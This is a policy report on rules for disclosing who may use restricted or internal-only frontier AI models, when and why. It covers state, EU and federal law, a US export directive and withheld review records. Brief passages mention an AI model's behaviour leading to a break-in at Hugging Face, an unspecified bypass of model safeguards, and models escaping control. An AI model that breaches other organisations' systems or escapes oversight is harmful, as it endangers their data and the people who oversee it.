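Accounts also differed on why Anthropic did not release Model 2. Xataka wrote that Anthropic thought it was too powerful to release. Anthropic told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions the company trains with no intention of releasing. thezvi could think of several good reasons, including that the model might be dangerous or might help competitors speed up. The reason matters to a hospital. If the model was too dangerous to release, the hospital should prepare for attackers to get something similar, but an experiment that Anthropic never meant to sell might not affect it.

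A deployment lag hurts outsiders more when models improve quickly. If the gain in a researcher's productivity doubles every month, an outsider who is three months behind gets an eighth of the benefit. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic estimated an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview, but said its research as a whole had sped up much less. Even six weeks of exclusive use gives a developer some advantage, and it could easily publish the date when its staff began using a model.

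Some gaps between internal and public models are hard to see because both have the same name. Kwon and Casper note that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to change code or start training runs. An outside safety researcher using the public version may therefore be studying something quite different from what the company uses.

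### Should rivals get the models too?

Supporters of "internal model transparency" want to close the gap by requiring a developer to give researchers at rival companies access to a model once the developer's own staff start using it. They aim to slow the race to automate AI research by making it less profitable to win.

Suppose company A has the best coding model and company B has the best scientific data. At present A can use its coding model to build a science model that beats B's, so B has to chase A in coding or risk losing in both. If B could use A's coding model, B could spend its money on data and leave the coding research to A. A would then invest less in coding, because its investment would help B as much as itself. Progress would slow without a government ordering anyone to stop. With such access, rivals could also test each other's internal models, and might have found the behaviour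 that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

To check compliance, an inspector would only have to confirm that rivals can use the same model as a developer's staff, but the developer could give rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price. Rivals could also train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic tries to block. A purely American rule would leave Chinese developers free to automate their research in secret. Companies would still want good coding models because customers pay a lot for them.

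The bigger problem is that companies that are behind would get better tools and speed up immediately, while the slowdown would come later, and only if the leaders cut their investment as predicted. More companies would then be close to the front, making it harder for them to agree on a pause.

Publishing a notice about a model carries much less risk than sharing the model, since rivals can't use the notice to train their own. A notice can still reveal research plans. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that reveals a new training run long before release by disclosing which family a model belongs to. They suggest giving such details to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay.

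Notices could also encourage rivals to invest more. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. An AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first if it didn't pause internally as well. A rival executive could easily draw the same conclusion and spend more. To avoid this, Charnock and colleagues would have developers publish only summary figures on computing capacity, but a truthful summary showing one company far ahead will still alarm the others.

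However, rivals soon find out about models that companies keep secret. unwire.hk reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' unreleased models talked to Axios for its November article. Rivals hire each other's staff and probably hear much more than Axios did. A hospital has no such contacts, so a notice would help it more than it would help a rival.

### When to disclose instead

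The earliest option is to require a notice when internal use begins. This would recreate the rush earlier, and companies would resist it most. The start of internal use is also hard to identify, because developers change their internal models constantly and don't need to ship numbered versions.

Regular reports avoid the rush, but they often fail to cover a model before launch if staff have used it only briefly. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it came out. Suppose a developer reports every 90 days with the same 30-day gap, and its staff use a model for 42 days before launch (staff used Mythos Preview for at least that long). A report will cover the model before launch only if it comes out between day 30 and day 42 of that use, a chance of 12 in 90, or about 13%. Without the 30-day gap, the chance would be 42 in 90, or about 47%. Regular reports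 therefore work well for a model that stays inside the company, like Model 2, but badly for one that will soon be released.

Reporting on a schedule also means relying on last quarter's model as evidence about this quarter's. That is reasonable while models improve gradually and safeguards are somewhat stronger than current models require, ideally strong enough for the models the company expects in six months. If AI research sped up a great deal, reports would have to come more often.

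Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if there is a significant change. But the developer decides which changes are significant, and may count very few. A capability threshold would give it less discretion by requiring it to disclose any model that was clearly better than everything on sale and had been in internal use for some minimum time.

Model 2 shows how a threshold can fail. Anthropic admitted that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models, so a model could get much better without its score changing. It also hadn't run all its tests. A developer can't discover that a model has crossed a threshold without testing it, so a rule should treat an untested model as if it had crossed the threshold.

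Letting developers wait before publishing protects their product plans, but the wait has to be short. If a downloadable equivalent arrives six or seven months after a model, a three-month delay uses up almost half the time defenders have. Developers can tell a regulator sooner than they tell the public.

One workable rule would combine these. It would apply to any model that clearly beats everything on sale at an ability covered by the developer's safety framework. The developer would tell the regulator after staff had used the model for 30 days, and publish an entry in its access notice after 90. With Mythos Preview, the regulator would have known at least 12 days before the announcement. For Model J, the public entry might read:

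> Only our staff can use Model J, and about 900 of them have done so since 1 May 2027. We use it for coding and for generating training data. Given the same 200 flaws, Model J built 130 working attacks and Model H built 90. We have not decided whether to release Model J, because we have not finished its safeguards. We will publish a decision by 1 November 2027.

A hospital can't apply for access to Model J, but it now knows that a stronger model than Model H exists and when to look for news of it.

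### Three hard cases

Developers train many versions of a model and discard most of them, and a notice for each would make the important ones hard to find. But staff may already be using an unfinished model for real work. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff used Mythos Preview widely "during the later stages of its development". The 30-day test handles this by ignoring versions that nobody uses. A developer could try to avoid the test by switching to a slightly different version every 29 days, so the rule should count successive versions as one model. It would still miss dangers that arise during training, like the one that led OpenAI to pause in September. Those call for a duty to report incidents, since they concern what went wrong rather than who has access.

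In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was hiding a shortage of computing power. A developer that withholds a model because it costs too much to run should still have to publish a notice, since its staff have an ability that nobody else can buy, and the notice should give cost as the reason. Outsiders can test that reason if the developer has to name a price at which it would sell access, which a large bank or a government might pay. If the developer won't sell at any price, cost isn't the whole explanation.

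**A model abandoned as unsafe.** After pulling GPT-6.1 Astra in September, OpenAI dropped it as a product for the time being but kept it as a line of research, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). "Abandoned" can mean that customers will never get a model that staff still use. The notice should state whether staff use the model, the company has only stored it, or the company has deleted the weights. The duty to disclose continues while the model is stored because, as METR pointed out, someone can steal a model that nobody is using. After deletion, a final entry explaining what went wrong would help other developers recognise the same problem.

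A company that has to publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them. Charnock and colleagues raise this worry about disclosing internal governance, and it applies at least as much to safety tests. Giving the details only to the regulator would help, and so would treating untested models as over the threshold. A developer that avoided testing Model J would then still have to disclose the model and admit in the notice that it hadn't run the tests.

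## What the law requires developers to publish

No law requires the developer of Model H to publish an access notice. California and the European Union require the largest developers to publish some information when they release a model, and New York will from January 2027. But the hospital could read everything these rules require the developer to publish and still not know whether it can apply for access.

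### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

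The main duty begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. One outside customer is enough, so giving Model H to its 60 partners is a deployment. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, so giving it to the two government testers is not a deployment. A bank that patches its own software with Model H is plainly using it, even if the developer calls the bank a tester.

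When a frontier developer deploys a model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card can serve as the report.

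The item on restrictions comes closest to covering who has access, but it concerns what users may do, not who may become a user. It probably covers Fable's blocked subjects but probably not the evidence that Mythos applicants must send.

The only date in the report is the release date, which has already come by the time anyone reads it. The developer may not need to publish a new report when it later opens Model H to the public, because SB 53 requires one only for a new or "substantially modified" model. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantially modified.

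The statute is weakest in requiring developers to explain why they restrict access. A large developer has to summarise only catastrophic risks, which could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. This doesn't cover a criminal who has Model H write an attack and then directs the attack personally, although that is the main reason for restricting Model H. Much the same worry was behind the restriction of Mythos Preview.

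SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that hid a chip shortage by falsely claiming that its model posed a biological danger would break this rule. It would be much harder to catch if it wrote only "for safety reasons," so the ban gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

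A developer may redact information from the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But it doesn't have to send the full text to anyone, or say that it left out information the law never required, such as a list of users.

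For internal models like Model J, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the hospital could not obtain them through a records request.

A developer could bind itself to do more. The law lets companies choose the standards in their frameworks and then requires them to follow them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If the developer of Model H included its rules for granting access in its framework, breaking them could cost it up to $1 million per violation, the maximum O'Melveny gives. It could still change the rules, but it would have to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The drawback is that a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

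### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day Model H's partners get access.

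New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The transparency report described in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* has the same contents as California's, so it leaves the same gaps on who gets access, when release will come, and why.

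New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, so it might be able to specify that "restrictions or conditions" include limits on who can use a model. It would have more trouble requiring a release timeline, since nothing in the list of required contents resembles one. California has no equivalent regulator for SB 53, a weakness that Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out.

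### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries this risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version*, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

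A provider must have a Model Report ready when it places a model on the EU market. Supplying the model to a few chosen partners, even free of charge, counts as placing it on the market if they use it in the EU in the course of business. Anthropic may therefore have had to report less in April, when Project Glasswing's partners were US firms, than after the programme expanded in June.

The Code treats restricted access as a safety measure. Its examples include limiting access to vetted users and widening it gradually as the provider learns how people use the model. A signatory's Model Report must describe each safety measure and its limitations, and explain how safeguards differ between versions of the model. It must also justify accepting the remaining risks and list the conditions under which that justification would fail. A report on Fable and Mythos that met these requirements would explain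 fairly well why one model comes in two versions.

The report also covers the next six months, including any new safeguards the provider intends to add. An official could use this information to make a reasonable guess at when Model H might reach the public.

Signatories must send all this to the EU's AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require them to mark or justify what they removed. A reader in California can therefore see that something is missing when a European reader may not. European officials, however, see far more than Californian ones.

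One provision requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators. No developer has to publish criteria for giving access to anyone else, such as hospitals.

### Federal bills and the fight over state law

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and Executive Order 14409 concerns what developers show the government, not what they publish. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites the congressional news service Roll Call, states would stop legislating on how companies build advanced models for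 three years, in exchange for binding federal audits of the largest developers. States could still regulate how people use the models.

On 23 July the same pair and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which grew out of that draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as awaiting action in committee. The bill copies much of SB 53, including the definition of "deploy", but some of its changes would greatly affect access.

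The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon if that help is not publicly available, so it would cover the main reason for restricting Model H. It would also give the developer a reason to compare its model with what attackers can already get.

Under the bill, a "substantial modification" can be a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a new feature. Opening Model H to the public might therefore require a second report with a new date.

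However, the developer could postpone publishing its report on a trusted access programme. If it gives partners access under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, it would have to send the report only to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security until it deploys the model without such obligations. Under this bill, Anthropic would have had a reason not to loosen its confidentiality agreements with Glasswing's partners, since doing so could have ended the postponement.

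The bill improves on California's redaction rule by requiring developers to send the Under Secretary the full text of anything they redact. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need regular assessments by a licensed outside body. If an official thought a developer had redacted too much from the public version of an assessment, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions.

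The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model in an emergency, including for particular categories of people. The order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the criteria for lifting them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The order would be close to a complete access notice, though the summary mentions sending it only to Congress. Developers would not have to provide this information about restrictions they chose themselves.

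| | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | California: in force. New York: from 1 January 2027 | In force | A bill |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with high revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | As in California, with extra duties in two tiers based on revenue and AI spending |
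| Trigger | Making a model available to a third party for use | Placing a model on the EU market | As in California |
| Does release to a few partners count? | Yes, unless they mainly develop or evaluate the model | Yes, if they use it in the EU | Yes, but the developer can postpone publication if they are under confidentiality obligations for security |
| Who gets access | Only general restrictions on use | Described to the AI Office. Public criteria for evaluators only | Only general restrictions on use |
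| Until when | Release date only | Six-month plans, to the AI Office | Release date of the model and of each substantial modification |
| Why | Large developers summarise catastrophic risks, which exclude most hacking directed by people | Full justification to the AI Office, high-level summary to the public | Risk assessments and results, including help with cyber weapons |
| Redactions | Developer describes and justifies them, and keeps the full text | No duty to mark or justify them in the public summary | Developer describes and justifies them, and sends the full text to the Under Secretary |

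The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. A state could perhaps still require developers to publish eligibility rules and prices for access, since these aren't obviously about catastrophic risk. A requirement to publish their reasons for restricting access would be much harder to defend.

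The White House has been trying to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over Colorado's law on automated decisions, and a magistrate judge barred enforcement in April 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the governor signed a much narrower version in May.

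In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, according to Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that he also signed two laws that month, which set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state register of them. Meanwhile, AI executives in Washington endorsed a federal approach that relies on the industry to regulate itself, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

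### What companies have proposed

Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, in July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, release a system card with each new model, and confirm publicly that they had complied. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would seriously compromise safety, if they briefly identified and justified each omission. Attorneys general could seek penalties, but a company would first have 30 days to fix the problem.

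The proposal doesn't cover who should get a model or when. The catastrophic risks it covers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and serious harm from models acting on their own against the intentions of their makers and users. Anthropic's proposal would therefore not have required the company to explain the hacking ability that led it to restrict Mythos Preview nine months later. The gap probably exists because nobody drafting transparency rules in mid-2025 was thinking much about restricted releases. Anthropic is very unlikely to have been hiding anything, since it published far more than the proposal asked for.

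OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at this kind of law, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he had signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

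OpenAI's request would cover some dangers in models that nobody outside the developer has received, but only when there is an incident. A developer that kept Model J to itself without an incident would still not have to tell the public anything. OpenAI also wants states to pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. It calls this "reverse federalism", though Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's lobbying, thought it seemed "kinda like normal federalism".

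### The cost to small developers

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, opposes most disclosure mandates. In *AI Model Facts*, published on the firm's site, Perault argues that penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures make compliance expensive. Large companies can pay the lawyers, while a start-up may have to take people off its product. Perault also argues that if each state had different requirements, the burden would multiply and the market would become more concentrated.

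This is a good argument against a broad mandate but a weaker one against these laws. A start-up that adapts someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, because it hasn't itself used the required computing power. New York also reduced the patchwork of state laws by copying California. Perault instead proposes a fact sheet listing the model's release date, languages, terms of service, standard test scores and training data cutoff date, along with the developer's headquarters. A small frontier developer in California already has to publish some of this.

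An access notice would add no work for a company that sells to anyone who pays, because the company would have no restriction to explain. A company that does restrict a model can easily list who may apply, but repeating tests and trials every three months takes much more work. A legislature could therefore ask small developers for only the list and the release timeline, and ask large ones for new test results as well.

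Revenue thresholds create a different problem. A laboratory that spends billions on research but has no revenue is exempt from California's extra duties, and the FRONTIER Act would also set a revenue threshold, of more than $50 million over three years. Such a laboratory may have the most to disclose, because it keeps everything it builds in-house.

### Compelled speech

Perault's legal objection is that the US First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. Courts most readily accept required commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. Perault cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court objected to making online businesses give their opinion on the risk of children seeing harmful material, and held that the First Amendment limits apply even when only the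 government receives the disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement for social media companies to report on how they moderate content, because it made them express views on contested subjects rather than state the terms of a transaction.

That distinction helps with two of the three disclosures. Whether a hospital may buy Model H, what evidence it must send and what it would pay are terms of a proposed transaction. The date when anyone will be able to buy the model is more or less a term too, though a company could object that an estimated date is a prediction rather than a fact.

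A requirement to give reasons is more vulnerable to legal challenge. A developer that explains why a model is too dangerous to sell is giving its opinion on a disputed question, and after *NetChoice* a legislature couldn't fix this just by keeping the explanation confidential. It would be safer to require facts: which test the developer ran, how the model scored, how the best downloadable model scored, and when the developer will run the test again. For example, "Model H built working attacks for 90 of 200 flaws" is a factual statement even if people disagree about what it implies. But Perault would accept only well-established tests, and the most informative tests of a new ability are usually new.

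These rulings bind federal courts in California but not in New York, so courts could strike down a disclosure rule in one state and uphold the same rule in the other.

### Boilerplate, and the first year of SB 53

Mandatory reports can be worded so carefully that they are uninformative. The Stanford analysis rates SB 53 as only partly adequate on transparency. It finds that the law produces a lot of disclosure but has no check that readers understand it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

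The first public test of the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. The dispute was over what OpenAI's own safety framework required, and the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

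Outsiders could make the accusation, whether or not it was correct, because the framework was public and the company had a legal duty to follow it. But the dispute was over unclear wording that OpenAI had written itself. A law that required the developer to name a test and a passing score would leave less room for such disputes.

Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone.

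There is little sign that SB 53 changed what companies wrote about access restrictions in its first year. It was in force when Anthropic explained in detail why it was restricting Mythos Preview and when OpenAI mentioned a government request for GPT-5.6 without elaborating, but it required neither statement. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish the first official summary of incidents after 1 January 2027, but the summary will be anonymised and won't cover who gets access to which models.

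## Restrictions set or requested by the US government

Some of the restrictions in 2026 came from the US government. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its best models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In August it finished a standing procedure for reviewing such models before release. A developer can explain a government restriction only as far as officials have explained it to the developer and let it repeat what they said.

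### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order says it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that the administration had earlier considered a mandatory 90-day review.

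The 30 days run from the start of the government's access until the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can then have the model before the public does, so it would allow a month of government access followed by six months of partner access.

Another part of the order directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital that can't get Model H is the kind of organisation the order is meant to help, but the order doesn't name an office where it can apply.

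The order also makes the government's access subject to "nondisclosure requirements". These appear beside protections for intellectual property, so they are probably meant mainly to stop officials from leaking developers' secrets. The order leaves unclear whether they also stop developers from talking about the review.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) also notes that the order never defines a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary review will miss models if large developers decline to take part.

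### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), posted the same day, said that to comply, the company had to switch both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit.

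The Commerce Department had used its power over exports to control access to an AI model, which no one had done before. Under export law, sharing sensitive technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the directive also applied to Anthropic's own staff.

The directive made clear who lost access, but Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Amazon and other companies had raised the alarm. Anthropic was evidently free to disclose that it had received the order, when it arrived and what it thought the reason was. The public learned the reason from Anthropic and from journalists, and nobody gave an end date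 for the restrictions.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the export licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The names in the annex did not become public. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the annex listed more than 100 organisations, and that Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

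The letter did not mention Fable 5, which had been open to everyone. This left the less restricted model available to a hundred vetted organisations and the safer one switched off. That makes some sense, because those organisations are easier to monitor than the whole public. But ordinary customers had no release date to plan around, and people close to the talks told Semafor only that the two sides were moving towards releasing Fable as well.

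On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the power to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. These terms are the closest the government came to giving a condition for release, but they became public only after the release, through a letter that Reuters had seen. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A hospital that depended on Fable could not tell from that explanation what might get the model switched off again.

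### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was still switched off, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It made the model generally available on 9 July, about two weeks later.

OpenAI had correctly forecast a release within weeks, but the only reason it gave for the limit was the government's request. Officials may not have told the company what worried them, or they may have told it and asked it to keep quiet. Protect Democracy alleges "on information and belief", meaning without direct proof, that the two sides negotiated a private agreement.

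The 30-day limit in the executive order also did not restrict how long the preview could last, because it covers only the time before partners get a model, and GPT-5.6's partners already had it. The government could have asked for two more months without exceeding any published limit.

### The framework of August

The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, an unnamed White House official declined to tell reporters what was in it, saying the government would not "broadcast" documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified. On 4 August officials went through the document with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders did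 not know whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, and much of the industry knew no more than the public.

Some of the contents leaked the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During a review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and several parts of the government share the reviewing.

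These rules protect a model from theft while the government has it, and publishing an outline of them probably wouldn't weaken that protection. The definition of a covered model is more troubling because, if the leaks are accurate, a company could read the whole framework and still not know whether its next model was covered. Leaving out open models also lets American developers avoid review by publishing the weights, even though nobody can recall weights after release.

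As of 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), neither the government nor a developer had to publish the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless disclosed that the government had reviewed the company's Astra model, so developers can apparently reveal a review if they want to. If they don't, their customers can't tell whether the company or the government delayed a release.

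### The trusted partners and the refused records

In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Partners get the strongest models before their competitors do, and RUSI notes that the trusted-partner label itself may be valuable to a business. Protect Democracy says that customers cannot tell whether their suppliers have early access, and that independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way to get it.

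Protect Democracy had asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September when it got no documents. Later that month it narrowed its request to:

- the text of the framework
- the terms for companies in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the same executive order set up
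- the documents identifying the trusted partners
- the legal authority for both programmes

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any information on the AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement between the two sides.

An agency that withholds records in a lawsuit normally has to give the other side an index describing each record and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index in this case, which covers 60 pages.

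| Withheld records | Date | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, 7 pages | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which partners officials had cleared, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same law, and confidential business information |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority, 7 pages | 24 May | Internal and legal advice |

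In the index, officials justified withholding the partners' names partly because they come from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. If officials choose from developers' customers, a hospital that no developer has accepted as a customer probably can't become a partner, even though the executive order mentions rural hospitals. Critics who suspect favouritism towards big customers can also now ask, more specifically, how many customers the developers put forward and how many the government turned down.

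A company can consent to the release of its own confidential business information. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to publish the categories of customer on their lists, the confidentiality objection would no longer apply, but the national security objection would remain.

That objection seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, which Protect Democracy took as an admission that the framework was unclassified. The national security exemption protects only classified information. Officials may have classified the document later, which the rules allow under strict conditions even after somebody has requested it. Or part of the document may have been classified all along. In that case the agencies would normally have to release the rest, but they told Protect Democracy that no part could be released separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in early November.

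Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director whose office sent the refusal, lost his job after the November elections. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, will replace him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Democrats take control of Congress in January and will be able to demand documents through its committees.

In the newest development, officials met on 3 December with six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that each company should hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, and that a committee of its board should review its compliance by the end of January. None of the published points covers who gets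 access to a model or when, but the auditors could check an access notice if a company asked them to.

### De Mooy's five questions

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposed a way to judge the framework the week it was finished. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that governments can reasonably review models with dangerous hacking abilities before release, but cares whether officials follow known rules or do as they like. The test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions.

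| Question | What De Mooy wants | What outsiders knew by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model subject to review? | The types of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides | Hacking ability matters. The rest comes from leaks |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum length, then release by default | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, with no known limit afterwards |
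| Who decides who gets access, and how? | Published eligibility criteria | Officials clear names that come from developers' customer lists |
| What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong? | A written explanation, a way out of the restriction, and an appeal to a different authority | Nothing |
| What will the public be told, and when? | Yearly unclassified statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews, summaries for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction | Neither side has to publish anything |

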